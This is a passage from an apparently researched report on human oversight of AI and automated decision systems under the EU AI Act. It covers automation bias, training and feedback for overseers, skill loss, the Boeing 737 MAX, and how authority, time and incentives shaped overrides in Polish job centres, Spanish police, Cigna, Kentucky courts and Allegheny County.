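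Berger and colleagues think most of the experiments gave participants no way to learn when to trust an explanation. In the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases and never learned the right answers. In their re-analysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' data, when participants got explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With feedback, the combination did better than either alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true value could be zero or negative. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied it deliberately, so something else about those studies might explain the difference.

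If Berger and colleagues are right, the remedy will be hard to use in many high-risk settings. A radiologist can learn from biopsies which suggestions were wrong, but a recruiter has no such check on rejected applicants, so she cannot learn which explanations to trust.

An explanation can expose an error only if it contains something the overseer can check that would look different if the output were wrong. "Ranked ninth because he is 34 and his heart trace is normal" is useful to a nurse who can see that the man is about 60. "Ranked ninth because of his overall risk profile" would read the same whether the ranking was right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation written by a language model may not describe how the model reached its output. The overseer can then find the reasoning sound when the output rests on something else.

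### Awareness is not reduction

The AI Act requires providers only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they point out that making people aware of a bias is different from reducing it. A lighter workload, for example, can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, but the provision does not require such measures.

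The experiments partly support them. The students in the simulator knew that the aid was fallible and followed its wrong instructions anyway. In Skitka's second experiment, one group also learned about the tendency itself and the two kinds of mistake it causes, which is almost exactly what Article 14(4)(b) calls for. This group followed an average of 2.6 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 in the group that was given ordinary instructions, but missed just as many events that the aid failed to flag as the other group. Awareness therefore seems to help somewhat when a system gives a wrong output, but not when it fails to flag a problem, as happened with the missed cancers in the eye-tracking study.

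Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider. The provider controls the interface and the manual, but tiredness, workload, accountability and the working environment depend largely on the deployer, whose listed duties do not mention automation bias. They argue that the "competence, training and support" in Article 26(2) should cover it. This reading is plausible, since it would be strange for the Act to name a danger in one article and ignore it in the article about the people exposed to it. They also take the stricter view of "effectively" in Article 14, that providers need measures that work, not just a warning.

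Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. One bad decision does not prove automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the system. An authority would need many decisions and some knowledge of the right answers, and the parties may still disagree about what counts as right. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider promises that its recruiting software will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software then invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. That is unfair by the provider's measure, but an overseer could look at the seven candidates and conclude that each choice was justified. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert testimony about the conditions of oversight, for instance about time stamps showing that an overseer approved files faster than anyone could read them.

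They also warn that a provider that fears liability for automation bias could design its software to make overseers doubt everything, perhaps with a warning on each output. Overseers would then override more correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people concerned. The Act mentions only over-reliance, so a provider has no comparable reason to worry about excessive doubt.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The draft standard on human oversight partly does this with a subclause on testing for automation bias. A test would need to include both wrong recommendations and cases where the system failed to raise an alarm, because the same overseer can do well on the first and badly on the second. Checking that overseers can define automation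 bias would not be enough.

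## What training overseers need, and what training achieves

Competence is what a person can do, training is the teaching they have received, and AI literacy is a general understanding of what AI systems are good for and how they can do harm. People can have one without the others. A nurse with twenty years in emergency care may spot triage software's wrong rankings without having taken a course. Another nurse who can define automation bias may still leave a man with chest pain ninth in the queue because the software ranked him there. A data scientist who could explain the software in detail may not know that a grey, sweating patient needs a doctor at once.

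### Competence, training and literacy in the AI Act

Article 26(2) lists competence and training as separate requirements for the people a deployer assigns to oversight, so a certificate of attendance at a training course does not prove that a nurse overseeing the system is competent.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Until July 2026 it required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and specified that nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They said a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller ones. A hospital that offers its staff a sensible online course has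 probably met Article 4, even if some of them learn little from it.

A deployer would have a weak case for extending this leniency to Article 26(2). It could argue that, because Recital 91 of the Act treats an adequate level of AI literacy as part of an overseer's competence, and nobody has to guarantee a level of literacy, nobody has to guarantee a level of competence. But the new sentence limits only "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, and the amendment left Article 26(2) unchanged. Lawmakers were also worried about a strict duty on every organisation that uses any AI system, whereas Article 26(2) covers only the people a deployer has chosen to oversee a high-risk one.

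The provider also has a part in training. Article 9(5) requires it to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control the risks it cannot remove, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have. If the ranking software often misjudges small children and the provider could fix this, it must do so rather than just train nurses to watch for the error. If it cannot fix the fault, it may be the only one able to teach nurses about it, since a single hospital could see too few cases to notice the pattern.

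### The rules in the United States and Canada

Both North American governments have set training duties for their own use of AI. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people who operate it have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be periodic and specific to the system. Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using high-impact AI that falls short of the memorandum's minimum practices unless they grant a waiver.

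The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases training requirements on a system's impact. A federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it produces a system, and the result determines which requirements in Appendix C apply. The 2023 text required no training for a system with little impact, and only documentation of how the system works for one with moderate impact. For a high-impact system, staff also had to complete training courses. At the highest level, the courses had to recur, and the department needed a way to verify that staff had completed them.

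Even Canada's highest level required proof only that staff had finished a course, not that they had learned anything. The American memorandum requires assessment but doesn't specify what an agency must assess or what counts as a pass. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent and also binds private deployers, but it prescribes no course, test or schedule. A hospital could borrow from all three by training each overseer on the particular system she will oversee, giving more training where more is at stake, and checking afterwards what she can do.

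### What an overseer has to learn

An overseer needs to know her field, the system she oversees, how to intervene and her own weaknesses. The table gives an exercise on each for the nurse in the emergency department.

| Subject | What the nurse has to learn | Example exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The domain | Which patients cannot wait | She ranks twenty past patients without the software and compares her order with what doctors later found |
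| This system's limits and typical errors | Which patients it misjudges, and what its wrong rankings look like | She sorts 60 past rankings, half of them wrong, into right and wrong, and gets the answer after each one |
| The means of intervention | How to override a ranking, exclude a faulty monitor, stop the software and carry on with paper | On a training copy, one monitor freezes without warning, and an instructor times how long she takes to notice and exclude it |
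| Her own bias | How far the software's list moves her judgement, and for which patients | She ranks patients before and after seeing the list, then counts how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one |

A general course on AI can teach her that software makes mistakes, but not that this software misjudges toddlers. The provider is best placed to supply the past errors and the training copy, while the hospital has to supply the patients' histories and the time.

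Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a before-and-after ranking with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started out weakest, and got worse for 26. Both of these groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did. They had noticed its influence, but apparently not whether it had helped. An exercise on bias should therefore show each trainee her own score and not just ask how she felt about the advice. (All the students heard the lecture, so the results do not show whether it made a difference.)

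*Implementation of AI in oncology*, a 2026 review, reports that most of the projects it covers gave users little or no formal training. One educational project showed trainee surgeons a one-minute video about AI.

### Trials with trained physicians

An experiment measures the effect of what researchers assign at random, so if every participant has taken the same course, the results cannot show what the course achieved. Three trials in Pakistan with physicians trained in AI have this limitation.

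Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran one of them with 44 physicians and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o on each. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged and the other half to receive versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

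Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. Physicians shown unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those shown some wrong ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both saw unaltered advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each affected case. Consulting the model was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

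A 20-hour course therefore does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial shows little else about training because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained physicians for comparison. Such physicians might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. The 14-point loss may also have come partly from errors that misled physicians and partly from the lack of the correct advice that helped the control group. Another group that received no advice would have separated these effects.

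To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to randomise who takes it as well as who receives right or partly wrong advice. They would then compare how much the wrong advice changes the performance of trained and untrained physicians. Measuring that difference with the same precision takes about four times as many participants, or 176 physicians instead of 44, which may partly explain why researchers have preferred the simpler design.

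In June 2026 the same team posted a trial of a different remedy, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, again with deliberate errors in three. A randomly assigned half of the physicians also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests and a coloured confidence signal for each case. According to the registry entry of the same name by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The signal was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if they were all 100% confident, and orange in between. The team found that physicians with the reminder and the signal scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95%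 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is promising, but it concerns screen design. The signal gave physicians information about each case that the control group lacked, so they may have been just as inclined to trust the model but better informed. The signal may also work less well outside the trial, because the researchers inserted the errors, and other models may detect such errors more easily than the mistakes that language models tend to share. One of the three raters was also the model that had supplied the recommendations. The trial cannot separate the signal's effect from the reminder's, but the signal seems the more likely cause, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could fail and followed it anyway.

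The remaining trial randomised access to the model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians took a course that included training on language models, and 58 completed the trial. Those who could use a model as well as conventional resources scored 71.4% and were no slower than those with conventional resources only, who scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Because both groups had received the same education, the result is not evidence of a critical need for AI education, as the paper claims it is.

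In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), American physicians who had not taken such a course gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4. Training could explain some of the contrast between the two trials, but there is no way to tell how much, so this trial cannot supply the missing comparison. Its physicians already scored 74% without the model, which left them much less to gain, and the two trials drew on physicians from different health systems.

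Skitka's second flight-simulator experiment varied the training students received. Teaching them about automation bias helped them resist the aid's wrong instructions but did not help them notice problems it failed to flag. The benefit was modest, though explaining a bias takes only a few minutes.

### Practice with a system that fails

Letting trainees experience failures may work better than telling them about failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated technical process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. All knew the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then recorded how much information participants looked at, out of all they needed to verify each diagnosis.

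Participants generally checked too little, but those who had experienced failures during training checked significantly more. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment is therefore fairly direct evidence that this kind of training increases checking, but with about twelve people per group, it was too small to show reliably whether the training also prevented wrong decisions.

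Ordinary work provides this experience too slowly. If the ranking software errs in 1% of cases and the nurse sees 50 patients a day, she needs about 60 shifts to encounter 30 errors, and someone has to tell her which they were. In the sorting exercise in the table, she sees 30 errors in an afternoon. But the exercise makes errors seem more common than they are, and a nurse who expects half the rankings to be wrong will override many correct ones. The trainer should therefore tell her the real error rate and end with a set of cases with a similar rate.

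Experiencing failures can also make people trust a system too little. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that people who had seen an aid make mistakes distrusted even reliable aids, unless they learned why the aid might err. Learning why increased their trust even when the aid did not deserve it. An explanation of the software's errors should therefore include the cases in which they occur, so that the nurse can trust it less for small children but not for everyone else.

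Good training increases an overseer's sensitivity, her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the overseer had a sensitivity of 1.4 and a false override rate of 1%, and 51 decisions were still wrong after her review. If practice raised her sensitivity to 2.0 at the same false override rate, she would catch about 37% of the system's errors instead of 17%, and about 41 decisions would still be wrong. A course that only makes her more suspicious would not increase her sensitivity, and the hospital can distinguish the two effects only if it also tests her on correct outputs.

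### Feedback at work

Overseers can keep learning after the course if someone tells them when they were right, though the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues supports this only weakly. Across all the experiments, whether or not the AI explained its outputs, people and AI together did 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when there was no feedback, and 0.12 better when there was. Neither figure differs credibly from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is only tentative. In the experiments without explanations, there was no sign that feedback helped.

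Berger and colleagues also had data on individual cases from three of the studies. Participants learned over time to follow an AI system that was better than they were, but only if something in the cases helped them judge when to follow it. Learning this improves average accuracy, but an overseer needs something slightly different, because she is there for the cases in which the system is wrong.

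Overseers may also fail to learn from feedback. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians saw an AI system's classifications of patients and what happened when those patients did or did not receive a treatment. The physicians struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the system. Nobody had told them whether the system had been tested, and the researchers suspect they assumed it worked. Telling them about known errors beforehand might have helped, though the experiments did not test this.

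An emergency department can give its nurses fairly good feedback, because doctors usually find out what was wrong with a patient within a day or two. The feedback should cover the rankings a nurse accepted as well as those she overrode, or she will never hear about the errors she missed. An employer can give a recruiter feedback on rejections only through invented or expert-reviewed cases, similar to those it would use as seeded errors.

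### Losing skill through disuse

Skills fade without practice, and operators get little practice when an automated system works well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly with industrial plants in mind. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they could not automate and expect her to monitor the system and take over when it fails. An operator who no longer controls the process by hand gets worse at it. She also finds it harder to remember how the process behaves, because people recall knowledge more easily the more they use it. Yet she takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than the job did before.

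Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. She also warned that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had acquired before automation, which later generations could not be expected to have. The first nurses to oversee software that ranks patients have spent years ranking patients themselves, but their successors may never have done so for a whole shift.

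The most direct evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas on the screen. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without AI afterwards. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 10.5. If the fall was real, the doctors missed adenomas in roughly one more patient out of every 17.

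Sánchez treats this as an early signal because the study was not randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have mattered. Critics have also pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness could have contributed. The study covers only three months after the change, so it does not show whether the loss lasts. It also does not show that AI harmed patients overall, since AI raised the detection rate in the randomised colonoscopy trial mentioned earlier. But a doctor who has got worse at finding adenomas unaided is probably also worse at the overseer's task of finding those that the AI misses.

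Sánchez proposes that units using AI regularly audit how well their staff perform without it, and adds that nobody yet knows how often or how thoroughly to do this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a centre would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period. The doctors in the Polish study averaged about 42 each before and 34 after. Such an audit can therefore work for a large centre or a group of centres, but it won't show within a few months that one doctor has got worse.

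The audit also has a drawback, because its patients go without the AI's help. The hospital can avoid this when staff make a judgement before they act on it. The nurse can rank a few patients each shift before the software shows her its list, which takes some time but doesn't deprive any patient of the AI's help. Doctors could practise on recorded colonoscopies.

Airlines use simulators for the same purpose. Every six months, airline pilots in the EU normally have to pass a check that includes emergency procedures. In 2009, a plane crashed near Buffalo after the captain pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it to avoid a stall. The US regulator, the FAA, later required airlines to have their pilots practise recovering from full stalls by hand.

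It matters which skills people practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls fairly well, even if they seldom did so in normal service, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Overseers of ranking or scoring software rely almost entirely on mental skills like these, so a drill that only has them press the stop button would practise the skill they are least likely to forget.

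### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines cannot train pilots on a system they do not know about. Boeing's 737 MAX had conventional (non-AI) software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer-based course, without simulator training, which was a selling point. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training.

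MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set it off on Lion Air flight 610. The captain countered it more than twenty times before he handed over the controls, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. A day earlier, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS used, and landed safely. Recovery was therefore possible for pilots who had never heard of MCAS. But Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would usually react correctly within about four seconds. The NTSB later criticised Boeing for not examining how pilots would cope with the other alarms that the faulty sensor would trigger.

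After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots written instructions for dealing with the fault. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the motor, as instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators had not required pilots to practise the procedure in a simulator, where they could have discovered how hard the wheel is to turn at high speed.

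When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to both the software and pilot training. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and cannot push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. Pilots also have to train in a simulator. Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets the same order for providers, with design changes first and training for the risks that remain.

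### What counts as adequate training

The North American rules and recital 91 of the AI Act all use the word "adequate", but none defines it. An organisation could take it to mean a number of training hours, a pass in a knowledge test, or a measured level of performance.

Hours of training are the easiest evidence to provide. They show that the deployer invested something and that the overseer had a chance to learn, which may be enough for a low-stakes system. But all the physicians who followed the errors inserted into GPT-4o's output had attended a 20-hour course. Hours alone also fit Article 26(2) poorly, because it lists competence as well as training, which would be redundant if attending a course were enough.

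A knowledge test at least shows whether the overseer understood the course. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, a survey of nurses at one Romanian hospital, offers some support for testing knowledge instead of counting courses. Nurses who knew more about the legal rules for AI were much more likely to follow the hospital's procedure for its warning system. Nurses with earlier training also followed it more often, but this link weakened once the researchers took knowledge into account. The survey captured a single point in time, so it cannot show that knowledge caused nurses to follow the procedure, since conscientious nurses might do both. Nurses who follow the procedure may also still miss a wrong output.

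Measured performance comes closest to what the AI Act means by competence. It also takes the most work to establish, because a reliable test needs many seeded errors for each overseer. A small clinic with two overseers may not be able to do this alone. The provider could prepare the cases once for all its customers, which would also make the results comparable.

For high-risk systems, deployers should probably treat training hours and knowledge tests as preparation, and use measured performance to decide whether overseers are ready. They would need to repeat the measurement after a major software update, because the new version may make errors the overseers have not learned to recognise. If one nurse on a shift does much worse than her colleagues, more practice may help her, but if the entire shift misses the same errors, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the workload or a lack of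 information, which another course will not change.

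## Authority, time and incentives of overseers in deployed systems

A well-trained nurse can recognise a wrong ranking and still leave it unchanged, because correcting it would take ten minutes she doesn't have or because her manager dislikes overrides. Article 26(2) of the AI Act therefore requires overseers to have authority and support as well as competence and training. The Act doesn't define "authority" or "support", but records from job centres, police stations, courts and a child-welfare hotline give some idea of what happens when overseers lack them.

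### Authority and the formal right to overrule

An overseer has authority if she can overrule the system without permission and without being penalised for it. A formal right means only that the rules or the software allow an override. A nurse has the formal right if her screen has a button for changing the system's output. She lacks authority if a consultant must approve each change, or if the hospital counts her changes against her at her next appraisal. The definition of human intervention in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) requires a person with both the competence and the authority to change the output.

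A simple calculation shows how penalties and paperwork affect her decisions. Let q be the probability, in her judgement, that an output is wrong. Overriding it costs her some effort c, plus a penalty P if the override turns out to be a mistake. Accepting it costs her A if the output was wrong, whether through a reprimand or a bad conscience. If she considered only these costs, she would override when

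q · A > c + (1 − q) · P, or q > (c + P) / (A + P).

If an overseer faces a penalty of 10 for either a mistaken override or an overlooked error, and overriding takes no effort, she overrides once she is more than 50% sure the system is wrong. If the penalty is 10 for a mistaken override but 2 for an overlooked error, and the effort of overriding counts as 1, she has to be about 92% sure. If she faces no penalty for overlooked errors, she has no incentive to override even when she is certain the system is wrong.

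Most people are not this calculating, and many will put up with trouble for a patient's sake. But the formula explains why two equally skilled overseers may behave very differently under different managers. Protecting an overseer from penalties reduces only P, so she may still have too much paperwork and not enough reason to care about the errors she misses.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

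From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. About one in three were placed in the third profile, for which most job centres had almost nothing to offer, and nobody could appeal. The software added up points for the answers to 24 questions. This was a fixed scoring rule, not AI, but the counsellors were in much the same position as overseers because they could change the profile the software proposed.

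Counsellors rarely changed the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry data showing changes in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the early figure at just under 1 in 100, and a later estimate was below 4%. Many counsellors did know how to change a profile, since 49.3% had done so at least once. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so 0.58% amounts to one or two changes per caseload.

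Changing a profile took more effort than accepting it, because the counsellor had to type a justification. The ministry could inspect these justifications, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. According to AlgorithmWatch, counsellors accepted profiles mainly because they lacked time, but they also worried that their superiors would hold a change against them if someone later questioned it.

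The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Counsellors under these managers were formally allowed to change a profile but lacked the authority to do so in practice. The ministry's training material also told counsellors they could change a profile if the person's attitude did not seem to match the answers, which is advice for detecting dishonest answers rather than correcting the software's mistakes.

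The low figure does not show that counsellors agreed with the software. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff also worked around the software without openly correcting it. A counsellor can change the profile by ticking a different answer, and the log will still record that she accepted the result.

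These workarounds did not always help the unemployed person. Homelessness, for example, was missing from the 22 possible answers about obstacles to finding work. Counsellors described one strategy in which they made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. They were exercising judgement, but as a result someone in serious need could apply for very little.

### Domestic violence ratings in Spain

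Since 2007 Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Her rating affects how much protection she gets. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases.

Under the police protocol, officers can raise a rating but not lower it. That seems a sensible limit on their authority, since an attack on an unprotected woman is far worse than an unnecessary patrol. But it makes the 95% harder to interpret, because an officer who thinks a rating is too high has to leave it in place, and the audit would then count that officer as following the system.

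The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that, in a review of 98 killings of women whom the police had previously assessed, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This does not prove that attentive officers would have raised the ratings. If most women in the system have a low rating, many of the women killed will come from that group even if the ratings are fairly good. Judging the officers would require knowing what they could have seen in the file at the time and how often they raised the ratings of women in similar danger.

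### Seconds per claim at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to review certain claims. The software compared the code for a test or treatment with the codes for diagnoses that Cigna considered a valid reason for it. If they did not match, a company doctor signed off the refusal. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

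Nobody can read 300,000 medical files in 100 hours, although doctors could sign off claims in batches and may have spent longer than the average on a few. The doctors had the formal right to approve any of these claims and, as physicians, presumably had the competence. But they didn't have the information in front of them, and under the procedure they apparently weren't expected to look for it.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster for routine tests, and that it denied no one care because patients had already been treated. Some of this is fair, and it makes the case weaker evidence about AI in particular. But a refused claim can still leave a patient with a bill. Cigna's description also supports the main criticism, because if the tool only sorts claims by code, the doctor's signature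 added nothing to the sorting.

### Kentucky's judges

Some overseers overrule the system often. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that about 90% of defendants would have been released without money bail at the first decision if judges had always followed the default, but about 29% were. The law changed decisions at first, but much of the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits.

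Kentucky's judges are elected, and their incentives were almost the opposite of those in Poland. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public will hear about it, but nobody will know if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble. In the formula above, A is large and P is close to zero, so even a slight suspicion is enough for her to override a recommendation to release. She would have much less reason to override a recommendation to detain.

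Freedom to override also allowed more bias. In an early paper, Alex Albright found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk level. Stevenson pointed out that judges in rural, mostly white areas changed their practice more than judges elsewhere. Both effects can widen a racial gap even if the score treats everyone alike.

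Albright later compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with similar cases without one. A lenient recommendation made judges noticeably more lenient in borderline cases. Her explanation is that a judge whose decision goes wrong can point to the recommendation. If she is right, a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge as well as the judge's beliefs about the defendant. This differs from automation bias, since a judge might think the recommendation is poor and still be glad to have it.

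### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

The best field evidence that overseers can help comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls its hotline to report that a child may be at risk, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 the screener has seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years.

For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into some of these scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. The screeners had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were taking some account of it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even for very high scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to leave a call uninvestigated.

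Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the same county had acted on the score alone, the share of Black children whose cases led to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The 20-point gap is simulated, because the county never let the tool decide alone. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners' decisions were more accurate, because they could narrow it by investigating families who did not need it.

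Several things probably helped the screeners. They heard or read the allegations, which the score did not take into account, and could look up a family's history, so they could notice when a score was wrong. Cigna's doctors could not do this in 1.2 seconds. The screeners had also made these decisions before the tool existed, and the county presented the score as one input among several. Most overrides were therefore an ordinary part of the job and did not have to be defended to a ministry.

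Under the definition of authority used here, the screeners lacked full authority because they needed a supervisor's approval for an override. Yet they asked for it and often got it. Asking may add little time or effort if the supervisor knows the work and can be reached quickly, but it may add a lot if a form has to go to a distant ministry. The definition describes the safest arrangement, but overseers without full authority can still be useful if asking for permission is quick and easy and they aren't penalized for it.

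Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed workers in Allegheny and found that organisational pressures and incentives also influenced how far they relied on the tool, as did their knowledge of the family and their beliefs about the tool's limits. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the cases differ in many other ways, so the comparison with Poland and Cigna offers only a plausible guess about causes.

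### Whether an override was right

Kentucky's judges overrode the system far more often than Poland's counsellors, but this does not show which group made better decisions. Judging an override requires knowing what would have happened without it, and that usually can't be observed once the decision has been overridden.

Suppose a Spanish police officer raises a woman's risk rating from low to high, the police protect her and no attack follows. Nobody can tell whether the protection worked or she was never in danger. Similarly, if a judge jails a defendant despite a recommendation to release him, the defendant cannot miss his court date or commit a crime outside, so nobody learns whether the recommendation was correct. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. Studying only the released defendants does not solve it,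 since the judge released them because they looked safer to her.

In Poland, internal ministry documents show that officials adjusted the scoring formula to put 60% of the unemployed in the second profile and 20% in each of the other two. They later aimed for 70% and 15%, and that adjustment alone affected more than a tenth of the unemployed. The officials did not estimate anyone's chances of finding a job. A decision about money set the limits of the profiles, so when a counsellor moved someone from the third profile to the second, no fact about that person could have shown that the software was wrong.

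Researchers have found a few ways around these problems. The fault in Allegheny let them compare wrong scores with corrected ones, though a corrected score is still only an estimate. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Researchers can then use the outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges release to estimate what would have happened to those whom strict judges detain.

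Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used this approach to study bail decisions in an American city. For 90% of the judges, overriding the algorithm made decisions less accurate, and most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen which recommendations to override at random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic recent events.

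All of these judges had the authority to override, but most made decisions less accurate when they used it, which suggests that authority alone is not enough. The study measures accuracy by misconduct after release, and a judge may have had other aims, but that is unlikely to explain why so many overrides looked random. It makes more sense to give overseers authority and then test how they use it, for example by planting errors in their work or having a second team review a sample of files.

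### When the law treats a human decision as automated

The problem of token human reviewers arose under EU data protection law before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

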